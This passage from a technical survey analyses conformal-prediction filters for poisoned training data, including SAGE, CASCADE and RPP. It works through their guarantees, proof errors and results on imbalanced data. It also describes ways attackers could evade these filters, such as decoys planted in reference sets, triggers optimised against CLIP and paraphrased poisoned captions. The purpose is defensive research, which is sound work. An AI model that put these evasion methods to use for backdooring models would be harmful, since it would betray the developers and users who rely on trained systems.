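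### An attacker who targets the reference set

Bashari and colleagues assume that the outliers are not adversarial. An attacker could break their condition by planting low-scoring samples in the reference set, making it look more ordinary than it is. The p-values would then be too small, and the filter would remove more clean data than alpha allows.

This attack does little damage. Even if every planted sample scores below the cut-off, so that F is 1, the bound rises only to α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). With 950 clean samples, 50 planted samples and an α of 1%, the bound rises from 1% to at most 1.05%. Replacing clean samples does more damage than adding planted ones. Swapping the 50 highest-scoring clean samples in a set of 1,000 for low-scoring ones would raise the clean loss to about 6%, but an attacker who can do that already controls data the defender trusts.

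High-scoring decoys are a bigger threat, since ten of them among 1,000 reference samples are enough to shield all poison that scores lower. If the defender draws those 1,000 at random from 50,000 scraped images, the attacker has to plant about 500 decoys to get ten into the reference set on average. Label-Trim would send the decoys to the annotators, because they score highest. However, a decoy needs no trigger or wrong label, so it could be a strange but genuine photograph that an annotator would rightly mark as clean.

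Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect classifiers that output a set of possible labels against poisoned calibration data. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, use each part to produce its own set of labels, and include a label in the final set only if enough of those sets contain it. A single poisoned sample can then affect only one of those sets.

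Splitting the reference data would not help the filter in this example. If the 1,000 samples were divided into five parts of 200, Scholten and Günnemann's voting rule with alpha at 1% would keep a sample when at least four parts voted to keep it. Two decoys are enough to control a part of 200, so an attacker could control four parts with eight well-placed decoys, compared with the ten needed without splitting. The attacker might be able to choose which part each decoy goes into, because the method assigns images to parts by a fixed rule, such as the sum of their pixel values.

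An attacker can also poison the data used to build the score. The physics paper lists this as a case where its argument fails, because contamination then changes the scores themselves and not just the ranks. Bashari and colleagues contaminated the data for their detector as well as the reference set. As contamination rose, the detector became worse at telling outliers from clean samples, so the 50 samples that people labelled included fewer outliers.

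### Reference data that misses part of the inspected set

A clean reference set can still fail if it leaves out some kinds of clean data. Han and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps with SAGE, a filter that uses very few verified examples. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones.

SAGE trains a feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images with the same label are close together. It then compares each inspected image with the 22 verified ones. The image's score is a weighted average of the verified images' values (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), with much larger weights for the most similar images. SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

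When the clean examples included the same number from every class, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When they were drawn at random without regard to class, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200, even where it caught less poison. With the random examples, SAGE also needed about five verified poisoned images, instead of two, to catch a similar amount of poison.

A random draw of twenty images from ten equally common classes misses an average of 1.2 classes. If the verified set contains no clean frogs, SAGE has to compare each clean frog with other animals and with the poison, and the poison may be the closest match.

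A conformal filter with one cut-off needs a reference set with the same class mix as the clean inspected data, because the two must be exchangeable. Taking equal numbers from every class works for CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size, but not for imbalanced data. Suppose 90% of the clean inspected samples are cars and 10% are trucks, the reference set has equal numbers of each, and cars always score higher than trucks. A cut-off that removes the highest-scoring 1% of the reference set removes only cars, and so removes 2% of the cars in it. On the inspected data, the same cut-off would remove 2% of the clean cars, or 1.8% of all clean samples, which is nearly twice the 1% that alpha allows.

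SAGE uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which doesn't guarantee a limit on how many clean images it discards. A defender who wanted that guarantee would have to rank the scores against an additional set of clean images. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, on attacks that make the model misclassify one chosen image, SAGE caught at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and discarded roughly 270 to 510 clean ones. After filtering, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

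It was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, reducing attack success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught only about half of the poison.

Requiring two confirmed poisoned images is also demanding, because someone has to find them first and they have to resemble the rest of the poison. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make the poisoned samples more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. They did not test this, or what happens when one of the 20 "clean" images is poisoned. With so few examples, one such mistake could cause the filter to miss all the poison that resembles that image.

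### Using suspected poison as the reference set

A defender with no clean data can try to extract some from the poisoned dataset. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, an image–caption model, to separate out a clean subset, then gives it to defences that normally need trusted data. This can work for training but is riskier for calibration, because images selected this way are probably more typical than clean images in general, so the filter would remove too many unusual clean images.

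CASCADE, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, calibrates on likely poison instead. It inspects image–caption pairs in which the attacker has added a trigger to the image and replaced the caption with one about the target class. It works in two stages:

1. CLIP turns the image and the caption into vectors. A captioning network then predicts from the image alone what the caption's vector should be.
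2. CASCADE measures how similar the image is to the predicted caption and to the actual caption, and takes the difference. A large difference suggests that the caption doesn't belong to the image.
3. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to these differences. Pairs that belong to the lowest curve with a probability above 80% go into a benign set. The 100 pairs with the largest differences become the poisoned reference set. All other pairs remain undecided.
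4. In the second stage, CASCADE scores the caption of each undecided pair by one minus its average similarity to the reference captions. Poisoned captions all describe the target class, so they should score low.
5. It computes a conformal p-value from the ranks of these scores. If the p-value is at or below a chosen level ε, the pair looks unlike the poison and joins the benign set. Otherwise CASCADE discards it.

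CASCADE tests the hypothesis that a pair is poisoned, so its guarantee limits how many poisoned pairs it misses rather than how many clean pairs it discards. With ε at 5%, it should keep at most 5% of the poisoned pairs it tests, provided the 100 reference pairs are exchangeable with the other poisoned pairs.

The reference pairs are not strictly a random sample of the poisoned pairs, because CASCADE picks the most mismatched pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the approximation is reasonable because the reference set is nearly pure. In their tests, 92% to 98% of the 100 pairs were poisoned. But even a reference set made up entirely of poisoned pairs can differ from the rest of the poison.

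Selecting the reference pairs by mismatch can bias the test if mismatch is related to the caption score. For example, if the pairs with the largest mismatch have the bluntest captions, such as "a photo of a banana", the reference captions will be more alike than poisoned captions in general. Poisoned pairs with vaguer captions would then look unusual beside them, and CASCADE would keep more than 5% of those pairs. This problem should be small in the standard attacks, where the captions come from templates with the target word filled in and so are similar whatever the image shows.

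The guarantee also covers only the pairs that reach the second stage. Poison that the first stage places in the benign set never gets a p-value. When Chen and colleagues trained a model after the first stage alone, BadCLIP, an attack that tunes its trigger to CLIP's representations, still succeeded 89.27% of the time. After both stages, it succeeded 0.26% of the time. In the published algorithm, the second stage only adds pairs to the benign set, so it can't have removed any poison already there. The extra clean pairs may have diluted that poison, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

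Clean pairs contaminate the reference set just as poison contaminates an ordinary one. They raise the p-values of other clean pairs, so CASCADE discards more clean data. Suppose eight of the 100 reference pairs are clean and score above all the poison. At an ε of 5%, a clean pair then survives only if it outscores at least four of the eight. If clean pairs rank in random order, 44% of them would fail. Raising ε to 9% would keep them, but the guarantee would then allow CASCADE to keep up to 9% of the poison.

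Chen and colleagues tested contamination by mixing clean pairs into a reference set of 50. For most attacks, the AUC stayed above 98% when 60% of the set was clean and fell to about 92% when 80% was clean. CASCADE's ranking is therefore robust to contamination, but the AUC doesn't depend on ε, so these tests give little evidence about whether the guarantee still holds.

### How well CASCADE works

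The main tests used CC3M, a set of about 3.3 million image–caption pairs from the web, with 0.5% of the data poisoned by each of nine attacks in turn. CASCADE discarded an average of 5.79% of clean pairs when detecting all the poisoned ones, ranging from 3.20% to 15.44% depending on the attack. Its average AUC was 98.67%. The local-density method that Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested on CLIP discarded an average of 7.85% of clean pairs, but did better than CASCADE on two attacks, including BadCLIP.

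Poison was so rare that losing 5.79% of the clean pairs meant discarding about 11 or 12 of them for every poisoned one. This loss still had little effect on the trained model's accuracy. With no defence, the model classified 58.90% of ImageNet test images correctly, and the attacks succeeded 80.37% of the time on average. Training only on the benign set from the first stage cut accuracy to 30.15%, because that set was too small. After both stages, accuracy was 58.17%, close to the 59.69% of a model trained on clean data, and the average attack success rate was 0.12%.

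CASCADE also worked against attacks on several target classes at once, even though the captions in such attacks form several clusters. With three targets, its AUC was at least 98.2% on all seven attacks tested.

Chen and colleagues then designed attacks against CASCADE itself. They optimised the trigger so that CLIP would match the poisoned image to the target class, which reduces the mismatch that the first stage detects. In two versions they also varied the captions, either by paraphrasing them or by writing new descriptions of the target class, to break up the cluster that the second stage relies on.

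| Attack | AUC | Clean pairs lost at full detection | Attack success without CASCADE | Attack success with CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger | 95.77% | 8.76% | 90.26% | 8.49% |
| Optimised trigger, paraphrased captions | 94.75% | 10.99% | 82.43% | 9.60% |
| Optimised trigger, new descriptions | 93.85% | 11.38% | 78.69% | 11.03% |

CASCADE still stopped most of these attacks, but their success rate of about 10% is far above the 0.12% average for attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The attacker optimised the trigger against CLIP, not the captioning network that CASCADE uses. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why the first stage still worked. An attacker who knew which captioning network the defender used could target it too.

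### Synthetic reference data

Generated images can also make up for a shortage of trusted data, since an attacker who poisons the training set can't alter them. *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) uses them in federated learning to screen the models that clients send to a central server. The server runs each client's model on the synthetic images and measures how uncertain its predictions are. It then excludes clients whose average uncertainty is unusually high or low.

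The synthetic images help compute the clients' scores, but the server sets the cut-offs from the ranks of those scores. In the main experiments it kept only clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles, so it excluded about 60% of them in every round, even if none were malicious. The nominal limit on false positives was also 60%, which is far too loose for filtering training data.

A balanced set of synthetic images worked better than an unbalanced one, and real images gave slightly better accuracy than synthetic ones. To filter individual samples, a defender would need synthetic images exchangeable with real clean ones, but these ones were deliberately unrealistic, with exaggerated colours and bold brushstrokes. Alharbi and colleagues show that the real and synthetic images form clearly separate clusters. They present this as evidence that the synthetic images don't leak private data, but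 it also means ranking real photographs against them would give p-values with no guarantee.

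## Setting one threshold for the whole dataset

The simplest way to turn anomaly scores into decisions is to use a pooled threshold, one cut-off for every class. The defender ignores the labels and ranks each inspected sample against the whole reference set. This suits a small reference set because every trusted score helps set the cut-off.

### The rank argument

Take n reference samples and one clean inspected sample, and rank the n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. Under exchangeability every order is equally likely, so the inspected sample has the same chance of landing at each rank. If it lands at rank r, then r − 1 reference scores are higher, and its p-value is r / (n + 1). The filter removes it if that p-value is at most α. Let k be the largest whole number that is no greater than α(n + 1). Then

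P(the filter removes a clean sample) = k / (n + 1) ≤ α

Ties can only raise a p-value, so the limit still holds when some scores are equal.

With 100 reference samples and α at 5%, α(n + 1) is 5.05 and k is 5, so the filter removes any sample that scores above the fifth-highest reference score. A clean sample has a 5/101 chance of being removed, or 4.95%.

The argument requires a scoring rule that stays the same for every sample. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in the popular Python library PyOD, including COPOD, ECOD and LOCI, don't meet this condition, so the p-values from these detectors carry no guarantee.

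A plain empirical percentile comes close to the conformal cut-off but removes slightly more clean data than alpha. Suppose the defender has 100 reference scores and removes everything above their 95th percentile, which leaves five reference scores above the cut-off. The filter then removes a clean sample if it falls in the top six of 101 ranks, which has a probability of 5.94%. With 20 reference samples, that probability rises to 2/21, or 9.5%.

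Chebyshev-type bounds are also distribution-free but much more conservative. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the share of any distribution that lies at least t standard deviations above the mean to 1 / (1 + t²). To keep that share at 5%, the defender must set the cut-off 4.36 standard deviations above the mean. If clean scores are normally distributed, this cut-off removes fewer than one clean sample in 100,000, while the conformal cut-off is about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The conformal filter would therefore remove poison that scores three standard deviations above the mean, but the Chebyshev filter would keep it. The defender also needs to know the true mean and standard deviation to apply the inequality, and estimating them from 100 samples requires a further margin.

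### The false positive rate of a single reference set

The 4.95% is only an average over possible reference sets. If the fifth-highest score in the defender's own set happens to be low, the filter removes too many clean samples from the whole dataset, and running the filter on more samples doesn't reduce this error.

The size of this error doesn't depend on the data or the score, as long as the reference samples are independent and the scores have no ties. For each reference score, the share of all clean data that scores higher is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The false positive rate is this share for the fifth-highest reference score, so it is the fifth smallest of 100 uniform random numbers. It therefore follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with a mean of 5/101 and a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. With n reference samples and a threshold at the kth-highest score,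 the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), a result that Bates and colleagues credit to Vladimir Vovk.

The false positive rate exceeds 10% only if at most four of the 100 reference samples fall in the top 10% of clean scores, which happens 2.4% of the time. It exceeds 8% for about 9% of reference sets and the nominal 5% for about 44%.

With 1,000 reference samples, the distribution is Beta(50, 951) and the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 percentage points. The standard deviation is roughly 1/√(nα) as a fraction of alpha. To keep that fraction near a tenth, a defender needs about 2,000 reference samples at an alpha of 5% and about 10,000 at an alpha of 1%.

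### Bounds for the set in hand

A defender who wants a stronger guarantee than an average over reference sets can use a stricter cut-off. For example, the Beta distribution gives the cut-off that keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of reference sets. With 100 reference samples, the filter may remove a sample only when at most one reference score is at least as high as its own. With 1,000, the limit is 40 reference scores, compared with 49 under the ordinary rule.

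This calculation covers a single alpha that the defender fixes in advance. Bates and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee that covers every alpha at once, so the defender can choose one after seeing the results. They replace each p-value i / (n + 1) with a larger number bᵢ. They choose these numbers so that, when n uniform random numbers are sorted from smallest to largest, the i-th smallest is at most bᵢ for all i simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The true false positive rates at the n possible cut-offs have the same joint distribution as the sorted uniform numbers, so the adjusted p-values are valid for at least a share 1 − δ of reference sets.

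Many sequences meet this condition, and Bates and colleagues looked for one that raises small p-values as little as possible, because those determine which samples the filter removes. Their main choice comes from a generalised form of the Simes inequality. With 1,000 reference samples and δ at 10%, it raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. A Monte Carlo version changes the smallest p-values by similar amounts and the rest by less.

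The next table compares the rules at an alpha of 5%. It shows how many reference scores can match or exceed a sample's before the filter keeps the sample, and the average share of clean data the filter removes.

| Rule | 100 reference samples | 1,000 reference samples |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical 95th percentile | 5 scores, 5.9% removed | 50 scores, 5.1% removed |
| Conformal p-value | 4 scores, 5.0% removed | 49 scores, 5.0% removed |
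| 90% confidence at one fixed alpha | 1 score, 2.0% removed | 40 scores, 4.1% removed |
| 90% confidence at every alpha (Simes) | 0 scores, 1.0% removed | 32 scores, 3.3% removed |

With only 100 reference samples, the extra confidence makes the filter miss much more poison. Under the Simes rule, a sample must outscore all 100 before the filter removes it, so poison that scores higher than 98% of clean data will usually stay. With 1,000 samples, the increase in missed poison is moderate. Bates and colleagues extend the same bound to raw scores, so a defender who prefers to choose a cut-off from a plot can read off an upper limit on the false positive rate at every point. These corrections protect only against an unlucky draw of reference samples, not against a reference set that comes from the wrong source.

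### Conformal backdoor detection in 2023

Two 2023 papers applied conformal thresholds to backdoors before anyone used them to filter training data in this way. Both named their method CBD.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, looked for triggered inputs sent to a deployed model. They scored each input by its distance from the average of 1,000 clean validation samples in the model's feature space, adjusted for how much clean features vary in each direction. They used one cut-off for all classes, with a safety margin of √(log(2/δ) / 2n) so that the limit on false positives would hold for the validation set they used with probability 1 − δ.

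That margin is the same size at every alpha, so it takes up a larger share of alpha when alpha is small. With 1,000 samples and δ at 10%, it is 3.9 percentage points. At an alpha of 5%, the filter would remove a sample only when at most 11 reference scores were as high as its own, and would remove 1.2% of clean inputs on average, compared with 3.3% under the Simes rule.

In Xian and colleagues' experiments, average false positive rates closely followed the theoretical limit. The model had not been trained on either the validation samples or the incoming inputs, so there was no reason to expect it to process them differently. This doesn't hold when filtering training data, because the model has been trained on the samples being filtered.

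In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) tested whole models by adding random noise to a few clean images and measuring how strongly each model's predictions concentrated on a single class. They used this measure because a robust trigger tends to enlarge the region that a model assigns to the target class. For calibration, they trained up to 100 clean "shadow" models on a small trusted dataset.

These shadow models had less training data than the models under inspection and tended to score higher, which made the test conservative. At an alpha of 5%, it flagged none of the clean models on three image datasets, but it caught only half of the models with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues then discarded the highest 20% of calibration scores as outliers. This raised detection of the BadNets models to 75% and false positives on CIFAR-10 to 25%. Their theory allows for the increase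 in false positives, because trimming 20% of the scores raises the limit on them to about 24% in large samples.

### RPP's score and threshold

*RPP* (2026), short for randomized probability perturbation, adapted the noise idea to individual training samples and combined it with a pooled conformal threshold. The method relies on the observation that a trigger is built to work reliably, so a model should keep assigning a triggered image to the target class when noise blurs it, while the prediction for a clean image should change more.

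RPP works in four steps:

1. Train a preliminary model on the inspected set, poison included.
2. Record the model's probability for each class on an image x, then add Gaussian noise to the image and record the probabilities again.
3. Take the largest change in any class's probability, and average it over J noisy copies.
4. Do the same for n clean reference images, and remove every inspected image whose average change is at or below a low quantile of the reference values.

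The score is

ΔP(x) = (1/J) × Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

where pₖ is the probability of class k and εⱼ is the noise in copy j. Low values are suspicious, so the ranks run in the opposite direction from the other examples here. If three noisy copies change an image's probabilities by at most 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, its score is 0.20. Most experiments used three noisy copies and 100 reference images, with alpha at 5%.

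*RPP* argues that this score makes separate thresholds for each class unnecessary. Clustering and spectral methods estimate a class's properties from its members, which is unreliable when the class is small. RPP examines each image on its own. If imbalance makes the model's predictions more stable, the reference scores also become more stable, and the threshold adjusts. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the threshold was around 0.5 for balanced data and around 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

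This argument shows that the threshold can follow a change in the clean scores as a whole, but not that clean scores are alike across classes. RPP calculates each image's score separately, but the probabilities come from a model trained on thousands of examples of one class and a few dozen of another. If the model is much more stable on the large class, a single threshold will remove too many clean images from that class and too few suspicious ones from the others.

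### RPP's stated bounds

*RPP* sets its cut-off at the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉-th lowest reference score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 reference images and an alpha of 5%, this is the sixth-lowest score. A clean image is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks and falls at or below the cut-off in six of them, so the average false positive rate is 6/101, or 5.94%. Rounding down and requiring a score strictly below the fifth-lowest would have kept the rate under 5%.

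Theorem 5.3 in the paper gives a lower bound of 1 + 1/(n + 1) − α on the probability that a clean image scores at or above the cut-off, which is 95.99% in this case. The rank argument gives 95/101, or 94.06%. The error in the proof is easiest to see at the lowest rank. The proof implies that a clean image always scores at least as high as the lowest of the n reference scores, but it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring below all of them. The theorem has the wrong sign on the middle term, and the correct bound is 1 − 1/(n + 1) − α.

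Theorem 5.4 limits the false positive rate for a given reference set to α + 1/(n + 1), or 5.99%, but this limit is correct only as an average over reference sets. The rate varies between sets according to a Beta(6, 95) distribution and exceeds 5.99% about 44% of the time. The paper's proof later uses this distribution, which contradicts the fixed limit. The proof then applies Chebyshev's inequality to show, correctly, that the rate settles near α as the reference set grows. However, the inequality is too loose to help with 100 images. It limits the chance of a false positive rate above 10% to 33%, when the actual chance is 5.8%.

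The paper also describes RPP as certified, meaning that it guarantees detection of any trigger above a certain size, but the proof doesn't establish this guarantee. The proof assumes that a poisoned image's score is at most some limit ζ and derives a minimum trigger size from that assumption. The researchers then set ζ equal to the detection threshold, so the proof shows only that a poisoned image which RPP detects must have a trigger of at least that size. The evidence for RPP's detection rate is experimental.

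### Results on balanced and imbalanced data

The researchers made imbalanced datasets by shrinking nine of every ten classes to the same small size. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. At a ratio of 200, CIFAR-10 keeps 5,000 images in one class and 25 in each of the others. In most experiments, the attacker put a trigger on images from the small classes and relabelled them as the large class.

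With the same number of poisoned images, the attack success rate rose with the imbalance ratio. Under extreme imbalance, poisoning 0.3% of the data was enough for a success rate above 95%.

It also made some existing defences fail. On MNIST's handwritten digits, activation clustering caught 61.8% of BadNets poison at a ratio of 2, 57.2% at 10, 31.5% at 100 and 0.1% at 200. Its false positive rate fell from 10.4% to 0.1% over the same range, so at 200 it was removing almost nothing. *RPP* attributes the failure partly to clustering's tendency to produce groups of similar size, which doesn't suit a large class with very few poisoned members. SCALE-UP, a detector that checks whether predictions survive a change in pixel values, still caught all the poison at a ratio of 100, but it also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. At 200 it caught only 0.1% of the poison.

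The main comparison covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the ten for RPP, activation clustering, spectral signatures and two recent detectors, TED and IBD-PSC. TED tracks how a model's representation of an input changes from layer to layer, and IBD-PSC checks whether the model's predictions stay the same when its parameters change.

| Method | Detection rate, balanced | False positive rate, balanced | Detection rate, ratio 200 | False positive rate, ratio 200 |
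|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 94.9% | 9.1% | 59.2% | 13.0% |
| IBD-PSC | 91.3% | 9.9% | 43.2% | 24.2% |
| TED | 90.9% | 9.9% | 36.9% | 20.5% |
| Activation clustering | 65.6% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 65.4% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% |

RPP did best on average in both settings, but its detection rate also fell by more than a third. At a ratio of 200, the rate ranged from 83.3% for BadNets to 41.5% for an adaptive blended trigger. The researchers didn't retune the other methods for imbalanced data, which probably favoured RPP.

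In separate BadNets experiments, RPP caught at least 84.5% of the poison on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and subsets of TinyImageNet and ImageNet, at every imbalance ratio tested. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, it caught 74.8% to 87.1% of the poison from six attacks and removed 10.9% to 24.3% of the clean images. Reducing the reference set from 1,000 images to 100 hardly changed the detection rate.

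RPP also worked when the target was one of the small classes. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and an imbalance ratio of 200, it removed 90% of the poisoned images and 6% of the clean ones. Because so few images were poisoned, it discarded about 22 clean images for every poisoned one.

The preliminary model has to learn the backdoor before RPP can find it. At a ratio of 200, the detection rate against BadNets was 72% after 20 passes through the data and 84% after 100.

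Two attacks targeted RPP's score. In one, the attacker used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate. RPP caught 99.7% of this poison on balanced data but only 46.5% at a ratio of 200. In the other, the attacker added noise to a fifth of the triggered images and kept their original labels to make the model's response to the trigger less stable. Detection fell from 90.0% on balanced data to 59.7% at a ratio of 200, where RPP also removed 26.4% of the clean images. The paper doesn't retrain models on the filtered data, so it doesn't show whether the backdoors survive.

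### Why RPP removes more clean data than alpha allows

With alpha at 5%, RPP's false positive rate in the BadNets experiments reached 23.9% on SVHN, 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet. It reached 36.6% on TinyImageNet with a different network, VGG16. Rounding up the cut-off accounts for only about one percentage point.

An unlucky reference set can't explain the rest. Under a Beta(6, 95) distribution, the chance that a set of 100 produces a false positive rate above 20% is about 1 in 50,000, and the researchers averaged their results over several runs. The clean inspected images and the reference images must therefore have had different score distributions, so they were not exchangeable.

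*RPP* doesn't explain the gap directly. Its appendices note that clean and poisoned scores overlap at an imbalance ratio of 200, but this overlap doesn't change where clean images rank among clean reference images. Its limitations section comes closer to an explanation, warning that unrepresentative calibration images may affect false positives. The explanations below are inferences from the reported experiments.

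One possible cause is a difference in class mix between the reference set and the inspected data. The paper describes the reference images in one place as coming from the same distribution as the inspected data, and elsewhere as a balanced set that the defender resamples to match it. An appendix tests imbalanced reference sets separately. If some of the main experiments used balanced sets, the mismatch could be large. At a ratio of 200, the largest class makes up about 96% of the inspected data but only 10 of 100 balanced reference images. If that class has the most stable predictions, the six lowest reference scores could all belong to it, and the filter would remove about 55% of its clean images.

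The separate test partly supports this explanation. When the reference set had the same imbalance as the training data, the highest false positive rate against BadNets fell from 31.2% to 4.7% on TinyImageNet and from 29.6% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10. But across the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, matching the class mix only lowered the average rate at an imbalance ratio of 200 from 13.0% to 12.4%. Class mix also cannot explain the excess false positives on balanced data, where RPP removed 16.2% of clean images in one attack and 19.6% in another.

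Another possible explanation is that RPP's preliminary model trains on the inspected images but not on the reference images, so it may be more stable on clean images it has already seen. The paper's check of its false positive bound is consistent with this. The researchers calibrated on some of 1,000 held-out clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on the rest, so the model had trained on neither group. They reported false positive rates between 4.0% and 5.5%.

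The paper presents these figures as 95th percentiles over 300 random splits, but with 100 calibration images, the 95th percentile should be about 10%, whatever the score. The figures look more like averages. If so, the typical rate is still near alpha, but the figures don't show what happens with unlucky reference sets.

Another experiment counts against unequal training as the main cause. If the model became more stable on clean images by memorising them, longer training should raise the false positive rate. On balanced CIFAR-10 with BadNets poison, the rate fell from 9.8% after 20 passes through the data to 4.5% after 100. At a ratio of 200, it rose only slightly, from 14.4% to 15.4%. Both causes may contribute in different experiments, and the published results don't separate them. A direct test would be to train the preliminary model on the reference and inspected images together, match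 their class mix, and measure the false positive rate again.

Even a perfectly matched reference set would limit only the total share of clean images removed. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the nine small classes together make up about 4.3% of the data. A pooled filter with alpha at 5% could delete every clean image in all nine and still meet its guarantee.

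## Setting a separate threshold for each class

A pooled threshold limits how much clean data the filter removes on average, but the removal rate can differ greatly between classes. Clean samples score higher in some classes than in others. A class of varied photographs spreads out further around its centroid than a class of similar ones, and a model is often less confident on classes with few training examples. A single threshold therefore removes a disproportionate share of clean data from high-scoring classes.

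### A pooled 5% in two classes

Suppose the inspected set has 9,000 clean samples of class A and 1,000 of class B. The scores follow exponential distributions, with a mean of 1 in A and 2 in B. The share of clean samples above a cut-off t is then e^(−t) in A and e^(−t/2) in B. If the reference set is large and has the same class mix, the pooled 5% threshold is the solution of

0.9 e^(−t) + 0.1 e^(−t/2) = 0.05

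which is t = 3.36. To remove 5% of each class, the defender needs a threshold of 3.00 for A and 5.99 for B.

| Rule | Clean A removed | Clean B removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold, 3.36 | 313 (3.5%) | 187 (18.7%) | 500 |
| Separate thresholds, 3.00 and 5.99 | 450 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 500 |

Both rules remove 5% of the clean data, but under the pooled rule, 37% of the clean examples removed come from class B, which makes up 10% of the data.

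The two rules also remove different poisoned samples. The pooled rule keeps a poisoned sample labelled A with a score of 3.2, but the separate rule removes it. If a poisoned sample is labelled B and scores 4.5, the pooled rule removes it, but the separate rule keeps it because about 10% of clean B samples score at least that high.

Switching to separate thresholds therefore catches extra poison labelled A if it scores between 3.00 and 3.36, but misses poison labelled B if it scores in the much wider range between 3.36 and 5.99. If most of the poison carries label B, the defender protects clean B samples but keeps more poison.

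### The class-conditional rule

To set separate thresholds, the defender ranks each inspected sample only against reference samples with the same label. For a sample labelled c, with n_c reference samples of that label, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores in class c at least as high as the sample's) / (n_c + 1)

The filter removes the sample if p is at most α.

Suppose the reference set has 900 samples of class A and 100 of class B. An inspected sample labelled A scores 3.2, and 37 of the A references and 20 of the B references score higher. Its pooled p-value is 58/1,001, or 5.8%, and its class-conditional p-value is 38/901, or 4.2%. Another inspected sample, labelled B, scores 4.5, and ten references from each class score higher. Its pooled p-value is 21/1,001, or 2.1%, and its class-conditional p-value is 11/101, or 10.9%. With α at 5%, the pooled rule removes only the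 B sample, and the class-conditional rule removes only the A sample.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) uses this p-value to predict labels. Vovk's method computes a p-value for every label a new object could have and outputs the labels whose p-values exceed α. A filter needs only the p-value for the label the sample already has, and it removes the sample if Vovk's method would leave that label out.

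Methods that divide the data into categories and calibrate each one separately are called Mondrian methods, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles. When the categories are the labels, the methods are also called label-conditional. They are used because ordinary conformal predictors guarantee only an error rate averaged over all labels (*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, 2016).

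### The guarantee and its proof

For every class c,

P(the filter removes a clean sample, given that its label is c) ≤ α

The proof applies the rank argument for a pooled threshold within one class:

1. Take the reference samples and one clean inspected sample, and fix all their labels. Suppose the inspected sample has label c, as do n_c of the reference samples.
2. Swapping the inspected sample with any of those n_c reference samples leaves every label where it was. By exchangeability, all orders of the n_c + 1 scores in class c are therefore equally likely.
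3. The rest of the rank argument carries over with n_c in place of n, so the filter removes the sample with probability at most α.
4. The limit holds for every way of fixing the labels, so it also holds on average over them.

The overall fraction of clean data lost is a weighted average of the fractions lost in each class, so it can't exceed α either. The separate rule therefore gives the same overall limit as the pooled rule, plus a limit for each class.

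*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the result for any fixed grouping by inputs and labels, so a defender could also set a threshold for each combination of label and source website. Vovk notes that categories can have different error rates, so a defender could set α at 1% for a class with little clean data and at 5% for one with plenty. According to *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023), the anomaly score can also differ between classes.

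A per-class threshold depends on fewer reference samples than a global one, so the loss in a class with a small reference set can be far from α. *RPP* warns that per-class statistics become noisy for small classes, but also that class imbalance can distort global thresholds.

Separate thresholds also can't fix a score that treats the trusted reference samples and the inspected samples differently. SCR, Yang and colleagues' filter, computes each class's shared direction from the inspected samples alone. Even in a clean class, this direction can follow chance patterns in the inspected samples, so they score higher than the reference samples. The filter produced more false positives when Yang and colleagues applied it to every class instead of only the classes that an earlier test had marked as suspicious.

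### Vovk's test on email

Vovk tested both rules on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or legitimate. He trained a model to estimate how likely each message was to be spam, used 999 other messages for calibration, and tested on 1,000 more. He set the error rate at 5% and repeated the experiment with eight random splits. An error here means rejecting a message's true label, as a filter does when it removes a clean sample.

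| Rule | Errors on legitimate email | Errors on spam | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 3.64% | 9.06% | 5.75% |
| Separate thresholds | 5.10% | 5.15% | 5.11% |

With one threshold, the error rate was higher for spam than for legitimate email in all eight runs. With separate thresholds, it was higher for legitimate email in five runs and for spam in three. The error rate on spam still ranged from 2.86% to 7.92% across runs, because the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

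A filter that removes clean examples at the same rate from every class can still remove them at different rates from groups within a class. Vovk also divided the messages by how many dollar signs they contained. Under the single threshold, the error rate was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for those with many. Setting separate thresholds for spam and legitimate email doesn't control this difference. If stop signs photographed at night score higher than other stop signs, a filter with a 5% limit for stop signs could remove most of the night photographs.

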